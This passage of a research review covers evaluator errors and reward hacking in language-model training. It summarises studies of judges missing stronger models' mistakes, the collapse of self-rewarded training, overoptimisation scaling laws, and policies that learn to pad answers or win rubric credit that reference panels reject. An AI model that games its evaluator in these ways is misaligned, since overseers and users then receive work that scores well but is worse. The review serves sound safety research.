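The talk left open how well an evaluator copes as the model it judges gets stronger. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 15 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. Each model wrote solutions and judged those of all the others. The judges saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. The problems all had known answers, so the researchers could count the mistakes. They included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 text-reasoning problems.

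The verifier mentioned in the last section was Qwen2.5-72B. In this study, it rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't explain the difference, because the researchers compared the models on problems that each of them had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B also hadn't become worse at judging correct solutions. Nearly all the judges recognised most correct solutions, and did slightly better with stronger writers.

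A weak model often contradicts itself or makes a simple calculation error. A strong model tends to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution reads well from start to finish. Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors and found fewer in solutions written by stronger models.

Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 400 are right, and a judge accepts all the right ones and rejects 68% of the wrong ones. It accepts 592 solutions, and 68% of them are right, up from 40%. Now suppose a strong model gets 800 of 1,000 right, and the judge again accepts all the right ones but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. It accepts 966 solutions, and 83% of them are right, barely up from 80%.

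Some of the drop from 68% to 17% may instead be due to Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belonging to the same model family, since a judge might be especially likely to accept a related model's mistakes. But the same pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subjects, so this is unlikely to be the main reason.

Using a stronger judge has limited benefits. Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging, but on hard mathematical problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the most capable judges. When solutions came from strong models, filtering them with GPT-4o worked little better than filtering them with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, because neither judge improved the results much.

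In Gupta and Joshi's study, the judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, without any shortcut that would make checking easier than solving. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected correct work. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake.

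Zhou and colleagues measured judges on finished answers but did not train a policy on the judges' verdicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a training study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The accuracies come from different problems, so they aren't directly comparable, but 65% is far below both thresholds. It is also far from certain that the mistakes in such verdicts would be random, and a policy could tolerate many more mistakes if they were.

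The results do support a more limited use of evaluators, since a strong evaluator can get much better results from a weak model. On 181 fairly easy mathematical problems, filtering by GPT-4o reduced a 9-billion-parameter model's gap to the 27-billion-parameter model in the same family from 10.3 points to 2.5. The more ambitious claim requires a weak evaluator to improve a strong model's results.

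### When a model judges itself

If neither people nor a stronger model can judge the work, the policy can supply its own reward. In the most common version, the policy attempts a problem several times, and its most frequent answer is treated as correct. Attempts that match this answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. Other versions reward the policy for being confident in what it writes.

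Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can work even if that answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong and just two of them agree. Those two get an undeserved reward, but the other six rightly get zero, so 75% of the rewards are correct.

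That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because GRPO gives each of the two attempts that agree an advantage of +1.73 and gives the rest a negative advantage. Training therefore makes only one answer more probable, and that answer is wrong.

He and colleagues show where this leads. They start from the formula for the best policy in the last section. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, the new probability of the majority answer is

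*p*′ = *p* · exp(1/β) / (*p* · exp(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

If β is 1 and the policy gives the majority answer 40% of the time, *p* rises to 64%, then to 83% and then to 93% as the process repeats. (A real training step moves only part of the way.) As long as the majority answer stays the same, the policy ends up giving it every time. If the policy was right 40% of the time on a problem and its wrong answers were scattered, its accuracy on that problem rises to 100%. If it was right 30% of the time but gave the same wrong answer 50% of the time, its accuracy falls to zero. He and colleagues call this sharpening, and show that rewards for confidence have a similar effect. Sharpening can make a policy more consistent, but it can't correct the policy's most common answer when that answer is wrong.

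Researchers trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. The model's main answer stayed right or stayed wrong on 22 problems, changed from wrong to right on two, and changed from right to wrong on one.

Their main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. The researchers tuned five kinds of self-generated reward, and the settings affected when training collapsed but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

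The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led the policy to write very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and one of the confidence measures declined more gradually.

Training remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes only how the policy handles those problems, while a large one changes its behaviour in general. In support, they found that the KL divergence from the starting policy was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) treats collapse as a collective effect among many problems and derives a size threshold for it.

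Early improvement is poor evidence that a model has supervised itself in any useful sense. The researchers also trained a policy on only 32 problems, chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The policy learned to give the wrong answers consistently, yet it improved on other competition problems. As with the random rewards in the last section, the gain must have come from abilities the policy already had. It probably became more consistent in general, which helps wherever its most common answer is already correct.

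Some models also collapsed sooner than others. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a related 1.5-billion-parameter model with further training in reasoning was still getting more than 80% of its rewards right at the end. Across seven models, those that lasted longer when trained on their own rewards also gained more from training with correct answers.

Average scores can miss some of the damage from training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose. But in the pooled results, the models lost the correct answer on 21.6% of the problems after training and gained one on only 0.7%.

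A model is a better judge of its own work when the task is much easier to check than to do. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination requires searching, but a line of arithmetic is enough to check it. The model solved 4,000 puzzles and judged its own solutions under a separate prompt. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting errors in its own judging, but then recovered and settled above 50%, and true performance kept rising. A version of the model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, while the basic version succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

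This is encouraging, but Countdown is close to an ideal case, and a short program could have given exact rewards. DeepSeekMath-V2 applies self-verification to the harder task of writing proofs, using a verifier that its developers retrain as the system improves.

### A little outside checking

Self-judging collapses because nothing corrects a mistaken majority, so a small number of correct answers might be enough to prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first checked that wrong majority answers were the cause. When they left out every problem with a wrong majority answer, training remained stable. They then let the policy learn from correct answers on 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing which ones. The figures are average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

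| Source of the answers | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Majority vote, with 20% correct answers chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct answers chosen by prediction, doubtful votes dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Correct answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference. With targeted answers, the largest model closed 88% of the gap between majority voting and full supervision, the smallest 71% and the mid-sized one 55%.

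The targeting depends on two small networks that, in effect, evaluate the policy's own voting. Both learn from the correct answers as they come in. The first predicts whether the majority answer to a problem is right, and training uses the majority answers that probably are. For the remaining problems, the second estimates how much the correct answer would change the GRPO advantages. The researchers buy correct answers for the problems where the expected change is largest and discard the rest.

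Discarding doubtful votes seems to matter as much as choosing the right problems. The researchers also picked the 20% of problems using perfect knowledge of which corrections would change training most, but kept the majority answers for the rest. With this approach, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 39.5. A policy trained only on correct answers to a random 20% of problems did better than one that also used the majority answers to the other 80%.

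Others report that even fewer labels are enough. *TraPO* (2025) nearly matches full supervision with correct answers for 10% of the data, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly better results than full supervision with the same share. Both use the labelled problems to work out which self-generated rewards to trust. These results are good evidence that such methods save labour, since they cut the number of human answers by 80% or 90%. They are much weaker evidence about work that people can't judge, because someone still has to know the correct answers to the labelled problems.

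A formal check can sometimes take that person's place. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the policy's majority answer and uses Lean to check whether it should be rewarded. If the check is inconclusive, the method discards the majority answer and uses a substitute reward that averages zero across the group. Gupta and Joshi report that one of the three models tested averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when trained this way, against 35.56 when trained with correct answers. The weak point is the translation of each answer into Lean, where a mistake can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. They put the precision of the whole check at 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it approved were wrong.

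Even a much less precise check can help if training doesn't rely on it completely. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with software tools that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved. When researchers used its verdicts to weight votes, the policy did better than with plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but the results got worse when they used the same verdicts to discard answers.

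## Why more training finds the evaluator's errors

Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more mistakes when stronger models write the solutions. Training can make an evaluator less accurate even if the policy gains no ability, because it makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the evaluator overrates.

### The selection effect in numbers

Take a policy that answers a question correctly 10% of the time. Another 89% of its answers are plainly wrong, and the last 1% are wrong in a way that the evaluator loves, such as confident answers with invented references. The evaluator gives these three kinds of answer scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0. (All these numbers are invented.)

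The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights answers by exp(score/β). Reading down it, as β falls, is like following a longer training run:

| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Flawed but loved | Mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 80% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 17% | 18% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
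| 0.1 | 57% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 0.97 | 3.8 |

At first, correct and flawed answers both replace plainly wrong ones. Success peaks at about 68%, when β is near 0.16. By then few plainly wrong answers remain, so additional flawed answers mostly replace correct ones. The mean score rises all the way down the table, so someone who watched only the score would not notice that success had started to fall.

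Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the starting policy, the evaluator scores the correct one higher 98.9% of the time. This drops to 50% for answers from the policy at β = 0.2, and to almost zero at β = 0.05. The evaluator still gives any given answer the same score as before, but the policy now writes different answers.

Making flawed answers rarer at the start helps little. If they made up 0.1% of answers instead of 1%, they would overtake correct answers at a β of about 0.043 instead of 0.087. The higher score that flawed answers receive matters more. If both kinds scored 0.8 and flawed answers started at 1%, there would always be ten correct answers for every flawed one, so flawed answers could never exceed about 9%.

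The same thing can happen without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed policy writes *n* answers and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. With the three kinds of answer above, the pick is correct 73% of the time when *n* is 23, 37% when *n* is 100 and 5% when *n* is 300. A larger group is more likely to contain a flawed answer, and the evaluator picks a flawed answer whenever there is one. Gupta and Joshi cite a related theoretical result that an imperfect verifier puts a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling depends on how many right answers the verifier still accepts when its standard is so strict that it accepts almost no wrong ones. Tests that use little computation can't predict that ceiling.

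### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reference evaluator, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used each one for best-of-n sampling or PPO training and recorded the reference evaluator's scores along the way.

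The reference scores first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the reference scores well:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*)

Here *R* is the gain in the reference score, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each set of results. *a* determines the early gain, and *b* determines how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce it. According to the formulas, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

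The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and seeing which fit the data, not by deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using groups of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for groups of up to 60,000.

Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the evaluator's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then selecting for a higher score gives

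expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, only half of every gain in score is real, but quality never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall they observed happened mainly because the policy moved towards answers unlike those the evaluator had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

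Larger evaluators held up better, with *b* shrinking smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved the results substantially, but going through the same data four times didn't help.

A larger policy did not exploit the evaluator more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest reference scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy reward and reference score. This is weak evidence, because the experiment covered only two sizes and both policies were far less capable than today's. The paper warns that its formulas may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

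At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty got higher proxy rewards but no higher reference scores. The penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to their settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways without affecting its reward. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy rewards, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

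The experiment's biggest limitation is that it used the reference evaluator in place of people, so it doesn't measure the faults a reward model learns from its raters. The reference evaluator was also from the same family as the models it tested, so it may have shared some of their errors.

### Later evidence

Later studies mostly support these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in *d*, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that quality rises and then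 falls therefore seems stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

The fall also occurred in more recent training runs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a process reward model, an evaluator that scores the individual steps of a solution. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 71% to 31%. In another study, a program checked the labels that a policy predicted in logic puzzles but not the rule behind them. Proxy and true reward diverged from about step 250, as the policy learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule.

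The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues found no neat rule. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest true quality an evaluator can deliver grows with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons it learned from. They trained evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from their reference evaluator, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each evaluator, they looked for the peak in true quality over 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

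With the smallest evaluator, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. With the larger evaluators, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better than log *M* when the labels had no noise. The general pattern also held when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

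Aouad and colleagues derive this rule from a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence the policy may use and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log *N*) above average. A policy can therefore run out of KL divergence or out of information. Once *K* exceeds roughly log(*pM*), moving further from the starting policy has nothing left to gain and risks overoptimisation.

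The model leaves out the important fact that real reward models generalise. In the model, a comparison gives no information about answers outside the compared pairs. The experiments used best-of-n and the exp(score/β) reweighting instead of an actual training run, and a reward model supplied all the labels. This is therefore good evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly shrinking returns in that setting, but much weaker evidence for any particular number in a real project.

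One step of the proof suggests where overoptimisation comes from. That step uses an ideal evaluator, which scores each answer at its expected true quality given all the comparisons. With this evaluator, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward for every policy trained on it, however strongly the policy selects for high scores. An answer that resembles nothing in the data gets an average score. A real reward model can give such an answer a very high score, and training will reinforce the answer if the policy ever writes it.

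### Low average error is not enough

It seems natural to make an evaluator safer by reducing its average error on the data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows what this can and can't guarantee:

|mean proxy reward − mean true reward| ≤ *C* × (root-mean-square error on the training data)

The factor *C* measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those in the evaluator's training data. It is the root mean square, over that data, of each answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the data. If the policy's answers have not moved, *C* is 1.

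In the worked example, suppose the evaluator learned from the starting policy's answers, and the flawed ones have a true reward of 0.1, like any other wrong answer. The evaluator overrates 1% of those answers by 0.9, so its root-mean-square error is 0.09. At β = 0.2, *C* is 2.7 and the bound on the gap between proxy and true reward is 0.24, while the actual gap is 0.16. At β = 0.05, *C* is 8.5, and both the bound and the gap are 0.76.

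The bound is nearly exact in that last case because the evaluator's errors are all on the one kind of answer the policy moved towards. If the policy had moved just as far towards answers that the evaluator judges accurately, the gap would have been small. An evaluator with low training error can therefore produce either a good policy or a terrible one. The theorem also assumes that everything the policy might write appears at least occasionally in the training data. Without that assumption, the error can be any size.

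Collecting more data from the starting policy may not solve this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers gives an inconsistent estimate for the policy that training produces, meaning one that doesn't settle on the right value even with unlimited data.

### When a proxy cannot mislead

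Is there a proxy reward that a policy can safely raise without limit? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that if a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (They set aside the useless case in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.)

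To see why, suppose a policy can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies. Suppose also that the same policy is best under both the proxy and the true reward, and the same policy is worst under both. Under the proxy, a third policy might score the same as a mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40%. Under the true reward, it might score the same as a mixture that follows the best policy only 40% of the time. The third policy then scores higher than an even mixture under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. This can be avoided only if every policy has the same matching mixture under both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

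This standard is extremely strict. In the worked example, suppose the flawed answer scores 0.11 instead of 1.0, while a plainly wrong one scores 0.10. A policy that gives only flawed answers gets a mean score of 0.11. A policy that is correct 1% of the time and plainly wrong otherwise gets 0.107, so the policy that is never right scores higher on the proxy. Training from the original starting point would still go very well, because correct answers now score highest. The theorem proves that a misleading comparison exists, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from guaranteeing that training will encounter it.

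Considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward, or only policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help. But if there are finitely many policies to choose from, and they don't all behave alike, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. For example, suppose a robot can either clean or leave each of three equally important rooms. A reward based on two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward based on the attic alone is not, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. All these results assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

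*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it is compared with. If we compare against the starting policy in the worked example, hacking begins once success falls below 10%, at a β of about 0.044. At β = 0.05, success is still 15%, so the policy wouldn't count as hacking even though 85% of its answers exploit the evaluator. The definition therefore misses policies that are still better than the starting policy but would have been much better if training had stopped sooner.

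### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

Whether a KL penalty can keep the policy close to answers that the evaluator judges accurately depends partly on how rare extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty may fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high scores are much more common than they would be under an exponential distribution.

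Suppose a policy raises the share of answers that score above 1,000 to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the mean score. If the chance of a score above *t* was originally 1/*t*³, that share started at one in a billion, and the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.013. If the policy instead raises the share of answers that score above a million to one in a million, the mean still rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. If the original chance was e^(−*t*), which is not heavy-tailed, the KL divergence is about 1 in both cases.

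So when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting one. This part of the argument doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. It proves that such policies exist, but whether training reaches one depends on how the training is done.

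Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the errors and true quality are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. The scores seemed consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for the highest-scoring text. A policy that wrote the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in mean score. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out worse cases.

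Bounded scores, such as rubric scores and yes-or-no verdicts, prevent this particular failure because no answer can be both rare enough and high-scoring enough to cause it. But the scores in the worked example are bounded too, and success still collapsed because the evaluator's errors depend on the quality of the answer. It overrates one kind of wrong answer and no correct ones.

Even an evaluator that is right on average at every level of quality can fail in this way. Kwa and colleagues describe one that judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that the evaluator has overrated by chance, so stronger selection never reaches the very good ones.

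They think that dependence of this kind also explains why quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, although OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy tails. Dependence seems the more likely explanation, because the tests on open models found little sign of heavy tails, and independent, normally distributed noise can't make quality fall. If so, limiting the size of scores won't be enough, and designers need to know which bad answers the evaluator overrates.

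### Training beside an exact reward

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program computes the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the program to find all the smallest sets of features that settle a decision.

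The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to explain decisions by naming the features responsible. The true reward combined precision (the share of named features that mattered) and recall (the share of the features in a sufficient reason that the policy named), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers trained the policy for 150 steps under various faulty evaluators, while the exact program scored every attempt without affecting training. They then tested it on 96 cases from four sets of rules it had never seen.

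Before training, they measured each evaluator's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. A tie counts as half an error. The policy started with a true reward of 0.731, and where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs:

| Evaluator | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
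| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards sufficiency only | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

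The sufficiency evaluator checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming nearly everything is almost always enough, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three settled the decision. If those three were the only ones that mattered, its precision would be 3/8. In the first of these runs, the evaluator's own score on the test cases ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

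Comparing the policy only with its starting point underestimates the harm, because the fall of 0.064 leaves out the improvement the policy failed to make. Training with the exact program raised the true reward to 0.871 on average, so this missed improvement accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the two final policies.

The evaluator that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage than several others. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so its attempts got equal scores, and 137 of the 150 training steps did not change the policy. The evaluator that missed a rule did no clear harm, because it still mostly ranked explanations correctly even though it gave many of them the wrong score.

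The language-model judge also did no measurable harm, although its scores looked too high at the start of training (0.884 where the correct score was 0.731). The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only identified which features an explanation named, and the exact program still supplied the features that mattered. This is an unusually easy task, much easier than deciding whether a medical answer is sound, and the researchers ran the experiment only once. The result supports using a judge for a narrow reading task after checking its rankings, but it is weak evidence about judges that assess quality themselves.

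Arunkumar and colleagues propose that the damage is roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps in which attempts got different scores. In their first set of runs, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply for evaluators that overrate explanations as for those that underrate them, presumably because a policy can learn to earn undeserved rewards. They fitted this rule after those runs, so the repeat experiments are a better test of it.

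The repeats used different software, a second small model and other settings. The sufficiency evaluator did damage in all ten, and in seven the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage was smaller than the 0.218 in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Generous evaluators again did more damage for the same selection error, but the uncertainty was too large to say how much more.

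In one comparison, the researchers gave the second model more initial training, which raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764 and the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. Perhaps a policy has to be reasonably good at a task before it can exploit the evaluator. None of the policies had more than about 4 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show how the effect changes in larger models.

The researchers also tested the padded explanations on real access rules from public software. The policy that had learned to pad listed nearly every feature that mattered, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest of any version. Its combined score of 0.779 was the highest, because listing too many features lowers the score only slightly on those rules. A program computed the score exactly, but the score failed to penalise the padding that the researchers wanted to detect.

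## What happened when policies were trained against language-model judges

The language-model judge in the access-rules experiment only had to identify which features an explanation named. In three sets of experiments from 2026, judges had to decide whether the work was good or correct. Some policies in each set learned to earn high scores for bad work, and in one set the reference evaluator also gave bad work high scores.

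### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference evaluator, checking the same answers against the same rubrics.

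On the starting policy's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge did worse in science than in the medical test described earlier, wrongly giving credit on 19.8% of criteria. Converting such shares of all verdicts into error rates requires knowing how many criteria the answers met. On a sample of 500 questions, the panel judged that the starting policy's answers met about 29% of criteria by weight. If that share applies here, the weak judge's false-positive rate in medicine was about 15% (10.3/71) and its false-negative rate about 23% (6.8/29). That gives a *J* of roughly 0.6, so random errors at these rates would have slowed learning without misdirecting it.

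To see whether the policy was exploiting the judge, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

This measure counts only what the policy has just started being rewarded for. It is also cautious, because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

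| Subject and judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the policy trained against the weak judge raised its score from the panel from 0.246 to 0.379 in the first 250 steps. That score then stalled, while its score from the judge kept climbing. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected almost two-thirds of the new credits the judge gave. This exploitation rate could rise just because a policy runs out of real improvements, but the number of wrong credits also grew.

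Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger policies didn't exploit a reward model more.

The strong judge clearly reduced exploitation, though it's hard to say how much remained. When medical experts marked answers to 100 questions, the strong judge matched their verdicts about as well as the panel members did. It scored 80.2 on a measure that averages performance on passes and fails, compared with 79.7 to 80.9 for panel members and 76.3 for the weak judge. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be cases where the strong judge was right and the panel was wrong.

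Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The starting policy scored 21.4%. Under the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper reports that this decline undid 25% of the gain, but the scores in its table give 19%.) Under the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Even training against the weak judge therefore improved the policy on this test, and the main harm was missed improvement.

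### What the judges got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the logical structure of each mistake without mentioning its subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. If a criterion for the head-injury question asked for a warning about delayed bleeding and an explanation of why blood thinners increase the risk, the judge might give credit for the warning alone. In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out the required reason. In the remaining 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic or made a related claim, but didn't make the claim the criterion required.

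The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the policies wrote more and more answers of the kinds the judges already misread, rather than discovering new kinds of trick. However, language models sorted the mistakes, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel that decided which credits were wrong.

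### A signal for when to stop

Running three leading models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable each answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric:

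gap = average over answers *y* written with the rubric of [log π(*y* | question) − log π(*y* | question, rubric)] / length of *y* in tokens

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. This is a sensible target because the starting policy could already write good answers when it saw the rubric. The panel gave those answers 0.75 in medicine, whereas no policy trained under the weak judge scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. Much of what the policy had to learn, then, was which points to cover without being shown them.

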